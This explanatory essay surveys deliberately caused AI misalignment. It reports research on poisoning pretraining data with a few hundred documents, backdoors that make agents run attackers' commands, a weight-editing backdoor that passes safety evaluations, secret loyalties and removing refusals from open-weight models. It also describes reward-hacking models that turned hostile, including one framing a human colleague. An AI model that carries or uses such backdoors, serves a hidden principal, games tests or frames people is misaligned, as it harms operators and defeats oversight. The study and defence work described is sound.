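# Misalignment caused on purpose: poisoned data, backdoors and harmful fine-tuning

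## How a model can be changed on purpose, and by whom

Misalignment caused on purpose is harmful behaviour that somebody deliberately trains or edits into an AI system. Attackers may plant examples in the data the system learns from (data poisoning). They may build in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. Or they may take a finished model and train it further on harmful examples. Most of the evidence on poisoning and backdoors comes from laboratories, whereas people routinely strip the safeguards from published models. It is not obvious which of two older subjects this one belongs to, misuse (a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm) or misalignment (a system's goals or dispositions depart from what those entitled to direct it intend).

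### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between small processing units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. The program makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. No part of the result can be read as an instruction. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain why this matters for security in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems. A scanner can flag a changed line of ordinary code, whereas a poisoned training example becomes part of the model's learned behaviour.

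Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train on the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete and indiscriminately reproduces the patterns in its training data, including false and toxic ones.

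Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second model that has learned to predict how human reviewers rank answers. For programming, they often come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The term "fine-tuning" covers any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, whether by the developer or by someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

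Developers release a model in one of two ways. They can keep the weights on their own machines and have customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets the developer filter requests and close accounts. Or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. In both cases an operator, the person or organisation that runs the model in a product or for its own work, may connect it to tools for browsing the web, editing files or running commands. A model connected to such tools is called an agent, and a behaviour planted in it can be an action, such as running a command, rather than text.

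### Who can reach which stage

Anyone who publishes on the web may get their text into a model's pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve this way without knowing the developer's methods. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean post-training data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The poisoned text linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. When the trigger was a file path containing an AI company's name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most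 0.06% of samples.

The researchers put the poison into the data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. A tenth of a percent of the data here is about 100 million tokens, but the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining attacks "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. They do report one success outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

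Developers also buy data. A supplier of training examples has a more direct way to influence the model than a blogger does, and Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to scrutinize purchased data more closely.

Post-training data are mostly private, so poisoning them usually requires an insider. Employees with access can study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them, and the two authors think companies probably vet these datasets less strictly than web text. Outsiders also have some ways to attack. If a developer trains on users' ratings, attackers can prompt the model for undesirable answers and give them a thumbs-up. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run malicious code, which is a risk for any operator who builds on other people's datasets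 or models.

An intruder who gains access to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without any training data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a method that Microsoft calls Lazarus. The researchers altered fewer than ten dormant neurons (ones that rarely activate) to detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and force the model to output an attacker's command. The method requires no retraining, and the altered model can pass standard safety evaluations. An attacker could get enough access by compromising an account, development pipeline or storage system, though Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique.

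Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct changes to the weights as a lower priority because crude ones, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, leave clear traces. They worried more about someone swapping in a whole poisoned model. Lazarus gives reason to doubt that ranking. According to Microsoft, reliable detection requires comparing the altered weights with the originals, so it matters whether the defender still has them.

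Customers have a more limited way to change a model. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their API, which lets a customer upload examples and use a private version of the model trained on them. The developer keeps the weights and can inspect the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the fine-tuned model. Other customers' versions don't change.

Nobody can apply that kind of check to weights that are already public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanies its open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that had their safeguards deliberately removed, from January 2024 to early March 2026. The count is approximate because an AI classifier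 sorted the listings. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, so copies survive when the original is taken down. Before November 2025, removing safeguards took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then a tool on GitHub reduced the work to a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of the most advanced systems. States have money, stocks of undisclosed software flaws, and teams that can keep working on a hard target, and they have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems before. Fear of exposure holds them back, since an operation against American companies damages diplomatic relations and invites retaliation.

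Insiders rank as "moderately likely" attackers. An employee may work for a foreign intelligence service or act out of conviction or a grievance, and already knows where monitoring is weak. The main deterrent is prosecution, but the two authors find a gap in American law. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as the authors know, nobody has tested it on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

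Executives are a particular concern because a chief executive can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that should catch tampering. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but they handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice.

In the same estimate, terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but small budgets and limited skills would push them towards crude poisoning of public datasets. All of these ratings are judgements based on motive and means, and there is no long record of attacks on AI models to check them against. Attackers may also work together, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* allows for combinations of an outside power, an employee and a misaligned AI system.

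Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who are after money. They argue that ransomware and stealing model weights pay better, and that tampering takes more skill than the profit justifies. They consider one scheme, in which an attacker buys certain shares and then biases a model in favour of them, but dismiss it because the model's influence on actual trades is too unpredictable. They may be too quick to rule these criminals out, since a ransomware gang could use a backdoor that runs any program on the victim's machine, like the one Hu and colleagues planted. Their argument still has some force because training runs take months and the gang could not easily tell whether its text had got into the training data.

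Most people who strip safeguards from open-weight models fit none of these descriptions. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 people doing this, 61% of whom had published only one modified model. Companies take part too. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored one.

### Five cases

Case A is a poisoned coding assistant. An attacker plants text in public code repositories, and a developer trains on it without noticing. The assistant writes sound code for nearly everyone, but when it sees a trigger, such as a naming style specific to government contractors, it writes code with a flaw that the attacker can exploit. Banerjee and Aarne open with a version set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials to study the company's data filters, and the company finds out nine months after release. The agent that Hu and colleagues trained is similar, but it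 issued a hostile command outright instead of writing subtly faulty code.

Case B is an adviser that secretly serves a foreign state. A ministry uses a model to draft its briefings. Somebody with access to post-training has given the model a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed and deliberately caused disposition to advance the interests of a specific party, called the principal. The briefings are competent, but they consistently underrate what the foreign state can do. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names executives at AI companies as possible principals. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a range of loyalties, from one that a single password activates to one with no trigger, where the model continuously assesses every interaction for a chance to help the principal.

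In case C a buyer downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and asks for help with a fraud. The model complies. It has no hidden behaviour, and the person who changed it also runs it. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meant for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

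In Case D, someone fine-tunes a model to write insecure code without telling users it is insecure. The model then becomes hostile on subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues observed this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, in 2025. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the result as broadly harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated contexts. Whoever picked the training examples chose the insecure code, but may not have wanted or foreseen the other behaviour.

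In Case E, the model shows the same hostility, but there is no attacker. A developer runs reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model learns to pass the tests without solving the problems, and wider misbehaviour follows. Jose and Stastny produced this effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. One of their evaluations gave the model an opportunity to expand its own role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. Across the evaluations, misalignment rose only in the training runs where the model learned to cheat. The set-up was artificial because the tests were wrong by design and the prompt hinted at the exploits. The results are therefore better evidence that training can have this effect than of how often ordinary training does.

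A model from case D and a model from case E might give the same answers to every question an evaluator asks, even though only one has a culprit. Should we classify these models by how they became harmful or by what they are now disposed to do? If a person put the behaviour there, is the model that person's tool, a misaligned system, or both?

Whether a case is treated as an attack or as misalignment affects who handles it, how money is spent and which rules apply. If the adviser in case B is the result of an attack, a security team will handle it and look for the stolen credential and the altered file. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers treat the integrity of the training pipeline as a security problem. If the adviser is a misaligned system, the case goes to researchers who study hidden goals, and *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* suggests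 they would likely say they have been working on this problem for a decade. Budgets divide in a similar way. Banerjee and Aarne want American research agencies to recruit programme managers for three areas: the detection of subverted models, the security of AI infrastructure, and the control of systems in use. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of a human insider, and that insider-risk policies have not yet adapted. Espionage law is aimed at foreign governments and a ban on abuse at ill-intentioned users, but case E involves neither.

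## What misuse and misalignment mean

People mostly agree on the easy cases. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a phishing email misuses it, and a chatbot that threatens its user when nobody intended it to is misaligned. The adviser in case B is harder to classify, because a person and a trained disposition both contribute to the harm. Published definitions conflict on such cases or don't fully cover them.

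### Who wanted the outcome

People often sort AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and accident. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defines each by who wanted the outcome. Misuse means the people involved wanted the bad outcome. Misalignment means the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, error caused an outcome that those in power did not want.

Grace doubts that this sorting helps with specific scenarios. In her example, Bob is thinking of buying an AI system that plans business strategy, and his business will struggle unless he does. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as businesses run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. The systems eventually make the future worthless by using all the resources in the universe to keep 21st-century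 companies nominally successful.

This outcome satisfies the AI systems' values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. The technology's makers or the legislators may also have erred in leaving the decision to Bob, which would be an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd exception.

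The example relies on a loose sense of "wanted". Bob accepts a worthless future in order to have a good business, but he does not want that future, so on a strict reading of the definition he has not misused anything. Planted behaviour is hard to classify even on the strict reading. Someone who builds a backdoor wants the harm, and the trained model, as far as a model can want anything, is disposed to bring about the same harm. Whether this also counts as "misalignment" depends on whether the attacker is one of the model's "human creators", which the essay does not settle.

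### Who the adversary is

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It focuses on a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because people and AI systems with bad intent require different defences.

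The paper divides risks into four areas and deals mainly with the first two, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

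"Knowingly" has a broad meaning here. In the fuller definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict it. Intrinsic reasons include an instinctive bias and a belief, instilled by training, that some harmful action is good. If the system makes a normally funny joke about death and the user, unknown to the system, is at a funeral, the harm is a mistake rather than misalignment because the reason for it is outside the system.

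The chapter that defines the four areas does not say where data poisoning belongs, and its wording supports two answers. It lists "incorrect inputs to the training process", such as training data, as one kind of intrinsic reason. Poisoned examples are incorrect inputs in the ordinary sense, and the definition does not require the error to be accidental. On this reading, a poisoned model that causes harm is misaligned.

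The chapter's longer definition of misuse suggests the opposite, because it includes a user who modifies or deploys the system to cause harm, as well as one who asks it for something harmful. Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues treat a customer who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards as a misuse threat. They also say their definition is similar to Brundage and colleagues' 2018 definition of "malicious use", which covers anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine somebody else's security. A person who poisons training data fits that description, even if they never use the finished model.

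Shah and colleagues describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They recommend defences from both areas in such cases, and leave open whether some combinations need defences of their own.

In that example the system is misaligned before any human attacker gets involved. The same is true of deceptive alignment, the danger that worries them most, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. By their account, this requires a training signal that rewards something other than what the developer wants, a model that generalises from training to an undesirable long-term goal, and enough capability for the model to plan and pretend. They are least sure about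 the long-term goal, and rate that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. An attacker who could train such a goal into a model would supply that step on purpose. The resulting system might meet the definition of deceptive alignment, but its likelihood would depend more on the attacker's skill and access than on accidents of training.

DeepMind's main definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on the developer's intent, which causes a problem when the attacker runs the company. If a chief executive orders staff to train a model with a secret loyalty, the developer arguably intended the harm. If so, the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment. One could reply that the developer is the company, not the chief executive. That may well be right, but it requires some account of whose intent counts as the company's.

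### Misaligned with whom?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned means little unless one says for whom. The paper uses terms from economics, where a principal delegates work and an agent does it. (Discussions of secret loyalty use "principal" more narrowly, to mean the hidden beneficiary.) An alignment problem can arise when the AI system's objective differs from the principal's true objective, or when one side has information the other lacks.

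LaCroix places misalignment on three axes:

- Objectives: how well the system's formal goal captures what the principal actually wants.
- Information: how far the principal can observe and verify what the system does.
- Principals: how many different people have a stake in the system, and whose interests it serves in practice.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. A system with a perfectly specified goal may still fail if nobody can check its outputs, and a transparent system that performs well may serve one group at another's expense. The axes also affect one another. For example, predictive policing systems learn from biased arrest records, which are a poor proxy for what the systems are meant to measure. The records also hide gaps in what developers, police and residents know about each other, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct the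 result.

Whether a planted goal counts as misaligned depends on whose interests are the standard. The adviser's objective in case B is wrong for the ministry, though it might be perfectly specified for the foreign state. The ministry also has two information problems familiar from economics. It could not assess the adviser's true characteristics before adopting it (adverse selection), and it cannot observe whether the adviser's work serves its interests (moral hazard).

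According to LaCroix, the usual problem with objectives is that AI systems have only the values programmed into them, and nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. A secret loyalty is a different failure, in which somebody specifies the objective quite well but on behalf of the wrong party.

LaCroix names developers, users, regulators and affected people as principals, and each has some claim to a say in what the system does. An attacker has no such claim. If "aligned" only meant "aligned with somebody", a system that faithfully served an attacker would count as aligned. The definition of misalignment therefore has to refer to the intentions of those entitled to direct the system. The definition doesn't cover how to rank entitled people who disagree, which LaCroix regards as a question for governance that engineering alone cannot answer.

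Other authors choose different reference points. Shah and colleagues use the developer. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* describes a misaligned model as one that may pursue a goal "the organization did not intend", where the organisation is often the operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows the reference point to be developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A model stripped of its refusals, as in case C, does what its operator wants and what its developer tried to prevent, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on which of them is the reference point.

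The same report also uses "misaligned" in a narrower sense. It describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, and calls the chatbot misaligned in the sense that it "produced outputs no one intended". A backdoor is never misalignment in this sense, because the attacker intended its outputs, but it usually is under the report's general definition, which requires only a conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

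### Integrity

Integrity is a concept from computer security that does not depend on a model's goals. Security specialists traditionally protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (the system works when people need it) and integrity (data and systems stay free of unauthorised change). Banerjee and Aarne define an AI system as having integrity when it is "free from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour. Their definition covers the weights, the training data, and the machines and software that train and run the model.

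A chief executive may have the authority to order a change, or may claim to, but giving a model a loyalty hidden from the company's staff and customers is still a "secret" modification.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or more wasteful of computing power. Subversion embeds malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. Examples range from a political slant to simple backdoors to secret loyalties. Only subversion raises a serious question of misalignment, because a sabotaged model performs badly but has not become disposed to serve anyone else.

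A system can have integrity without being aligned. Nobody tampered with the model in case E, and it still became hostile. An unauthorised change can also be harmless, as when an employee secretly trains a model to be more careful with medical questions.

Misalignment and integrity also require different evidence. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs. Integrity depends on the model's history. Suppose a developer includes a bad dataset in one training run by mistake, and an attacker slips the same dataset into another. The two runs could produce identical weights, but only the attacker's run involved a breach of integrity. Telling them apart would take something like a record of who added the data.

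Judging integrity still requires someone to decide which changes are authorised. People who download an open-weight model and remove its refusals are knowingly altering a copy they control. It would be odd to say they had violated that copy's integrity, even if the developer objects.

### How published frameworks file these cases

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's use of the system. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information. An integrity violation makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Misuse enablement means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

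The guide's index names can be set beside those of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*:

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | "Integrity Violations" and "Availability Violations" | An attack on AI systems, within "Cyberattacks" |
| Backdoor | "Integrity Violations" and "Privacy Compromises" | "Tampering", within "Cyberattacks" |
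| Implanted goal | No separate entry | "Hidden objectives", a form of tampering |
| Maliciously built model passed on to others | "Supply Chain Attacks" | "Supply chain compromises", within "Cyberattacks" |
| Misalignment that nobody planted | Outside the guide's scope | "Loss of control" |

NIST's definition of an integrity violation comes close to describing a system aligned with the wrong party, and the index lists "Misaligned Outputs" under "Integrity Violations", next to backdoor poisoning. But NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, not the condition of the model, so the same technique can appear in several categories. Poisoning data to make a model summarise certain texts wrongly is an integrity violation. If the poisoned data instead plants a word that switches off the model's refusals for whoever types it, the attack fits the definition of misuse enablement, as does fine-tuning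 that removes refusals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers planted behaviour and misalignment in separate chapters. Tampering comes under malicious use, in a passage on AI systems as targets of attack, and misalignment comes under malfunctions. It says misalignment can arise from flawed proxies for the intended goal or from wrong lessons drawn from training data, and neither explanation involves an attacker. Its discussion of loss of control also distinguishes systems that somebody designs or instructs to undermine human control from systems that do so because they are misaligned. The report notes that, as of February 2026, nobody had established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and researchers disagreed about whether ordinary security measures would be enough to prevent it.

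Companies' statements also tend to treat the problem as one of security. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, has a category called "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which includes manipulation that causes unsafe behaviour. The category contains a Mastercard report's warning about data poisoning and a requirement that suppliers keep a catalogue of trusted data sources, partly to protect against backdoors.

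This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. NIST was classifying attacks, so it could hardly have classified poisoning as anything else, and a company that writes about cybersecurity will naturally treat poisoning as a cybersecurity problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stronger evidence because it had both headings available and chose malicious use. But its general definition of misalignment would also cover most of the systems it describes as tampered with, and it gives no reason for excluding them.

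### Four tests

The definitions conflict largely because they address different questions. One is whether someone changed the model secretly or without authorisation. The answer separates most planted behaviour from accidents of training, but it cannot show whether the changed model is a person's tool, a misaligned system or both. Four further tests are relevant to that question.

**Who wanted the harm?** This is Grace's criterion. Accepting a harm, as Bob does, is different from wanting it. Each harm also needs its own answer, since whoever trained the model in case D may have wanted only the insecure code. Investigators would look for the answer mostly outside the model, in messages, payments and access logs. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the main potential attackers, so investigators might find that another AI system, rather than a person, planted the goal.

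**Does the system act against its developer and operator?** The developer comes from DeepMind's definition, and the operator from the work on insider risk. The test has to include both because they can want different things, as when an operator removes the developer's safeguards. It should also compare the system's conduct with what each party would accept if fully informed, because a deceived ministry may be satisfied with its briefings. If the developer's chief executive is the attacker, the system may not be acting against the developer in any simple sense, but it is still acting against the operator.

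An attacker who intended harm at the start may not still control the system later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from accidental to intentional, and says that people could cause one by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Someone who did that would be giving up control on purpose.

Attackers also differ in how much they direct the model. An attacker who has to enter a password each time controls it closely. One who uses a date as the trigger makes a single decision and then waits. If the model looks for its own opportunities to help the attacker, the attacker may never communicate with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control. That excludes a model that responds to an attacker's password, because the attacker has some control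 over it even though its operator has lost control.

**Would the harm remain if the attacker vanished?** Suppose the attacker dies and leaves no instructions. A backdoor triggered by a password stays in the weights, but the harm stops if nobody else knows or discovers the password. A backdoor triggered by a date still activates on schedule. Both dispositions outlast the attacker, but only the first needs a living person to trigger it, so the test is based on whether the harm continues and not just on what is in the weights.

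An agent that an attacker is directing may stay harmful without that direction. For example, a secretly loyal agent might receive regular instructions from an attacker but keep serving the same cause if they stopped, so removing the attacker would not make it safe. An evaluator can partly check for this by running the model in realistic conditions without a trigger or instructions from the attacker. Finding no harmful behavior would not rule out a trigger that the evaluator had failed to reproduce.

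## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can require less access than any other way of changing a model, since an attacker may only have to publish text and wait for a developer to train on it. In experiments it has produced gibberish, hostile commands and simple preferences. Evidence that it has worked outside the laboratory is much weaker.

### Poisoning, accident and prompt injection

Intention separates poisoning from accidental contamination. If a developer scrapes a forum full of bad medical advice and the model repeats it, the data are contaminated, but nobody corrupted the model on purpose. Propaganda is harder to classify. A state broadcaster writing for human readers may skew a model's answers without trying to. If it publishes pages mainly so that crawlers (programs that collect web text) will pick them up for training, it is poisoning the data. A publisher may also want both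 to reach readers and to influence models, and outsiders usually have to guess at its motives.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow the instruction, but its weights stay the same. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a new page can affect their answers without any training.

Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. They probably found the article through web search, rather than learning it from training data as Schneier's title implies, because pretraining alone takes weeks or months. Planted training data should affect a chatbot's answers only after a new model comes out, and the effect should persist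 with web search switched off.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Each time a model trains on a poisoned document, its weights shift to make the planted text slightly more likely. Training on other documents often counteracts this shift. A false claim about Paris, for example, competes with thousands of true ones. But a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else has almost no competition, so adding clean documents may do little to weaken what the model has learned about it. This is a plausible explanation of the results below, though the experiments did not test it directly.

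Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write normally until it saw the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

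The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when tokens are less predictable. Text was already visibly degraded at an increase of 50, and the successfully poisoned models finished with increases above 200.

In the main comparison each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw much more clean text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes 420,000 tokens for 250 of them. Dividing by the size of the training set gives the poisoned share:

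| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | 0.000004% |

The last row is a calculation, because the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of this length instead of 250. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a larger training set does not protect the developer. A larger training set also gives the attacker more places to plant text.

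In two other settings, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

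However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and the researchers did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that more complex behaviours may be harder to plant. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting text into the dataset rather than producing enough of it, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

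Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* how often comments planted on web pages would end up in pretraining data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. The researchers consider that feasible with automated posting.

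The comparison with 250 documents favors the attacker because Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. The estimate also relies on one openly published filtering process, and no one checked the estimate by posting comments on real sites.

### From gibberish to hostile commands

Hu and colleagues showed that a more dangerous behaviour can survive post-training. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as command-line agents, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, and clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 92.7% after two further stages of post-training. The rate was lower after pretraining because the base model had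 not yet learned the chat format.

These percentages depend on a generous way of counting, in which one hostile command in 32 attempts is enough. The researchers also reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded:

| Parameters | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
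| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare symbols | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model's figure for a user making a single request is about 51%. If an attacker's trigger appears in a company's file paths every day, the 32-attempt figure is more informative, because one success may be enough to take over a machine.

Repeating a prompt helps the attacker less than one might expect. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on certain prompts or in certain training runs. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. With the file-path trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

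The wording of the poison mattered a lot. Some documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in prose, for example in a note about a software change. In the largest model, the prose version reached 92.7% with the file-path trigger, and the conversations reached 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model something like a fact, which it can apply in new situations, while the conversations teach it to imitate a response, which clean post-training overwrites more easily.

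Hu and colleagues got no successes in any run with 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish. With 2,500 documents, at most 1.4% of prompts succeeded, even allowing 32 attempts. Their documents were much shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The hostile command was therefore much harder to plant and preserve than gibberish, even with a similar amount of text.

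The planted command was also a fixed piece of text, whereas the coding assistant in case A would have to write flaws suited to each program it worked on. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning can plant a behaviour that flexible, and so far their result looks more like a hidden automatic response than a goal.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference to the number of poisoned documents an attack needed. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text and poison, and found that larger models were more vulnerable.

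Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect of poisoning from the largest models than from the smallest. They planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, base models of every size chose the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of that effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

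This might be because the planted behaviours differ. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which clean fine-tuning can change, whereas clean data rarely include a backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues also mention the *Sleeper Agents* study, in which backdoors planted after pretraining were more likely to persist in large models. But Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, which may have made it easier to overwrite, as with Hu and colleagues' sample conversations. The evidence suggests that more parameters and more clean data are not a reliable defence, but it doesn't support a general rule that larger models are easier to poison.

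### Traits that pass through unrelated data

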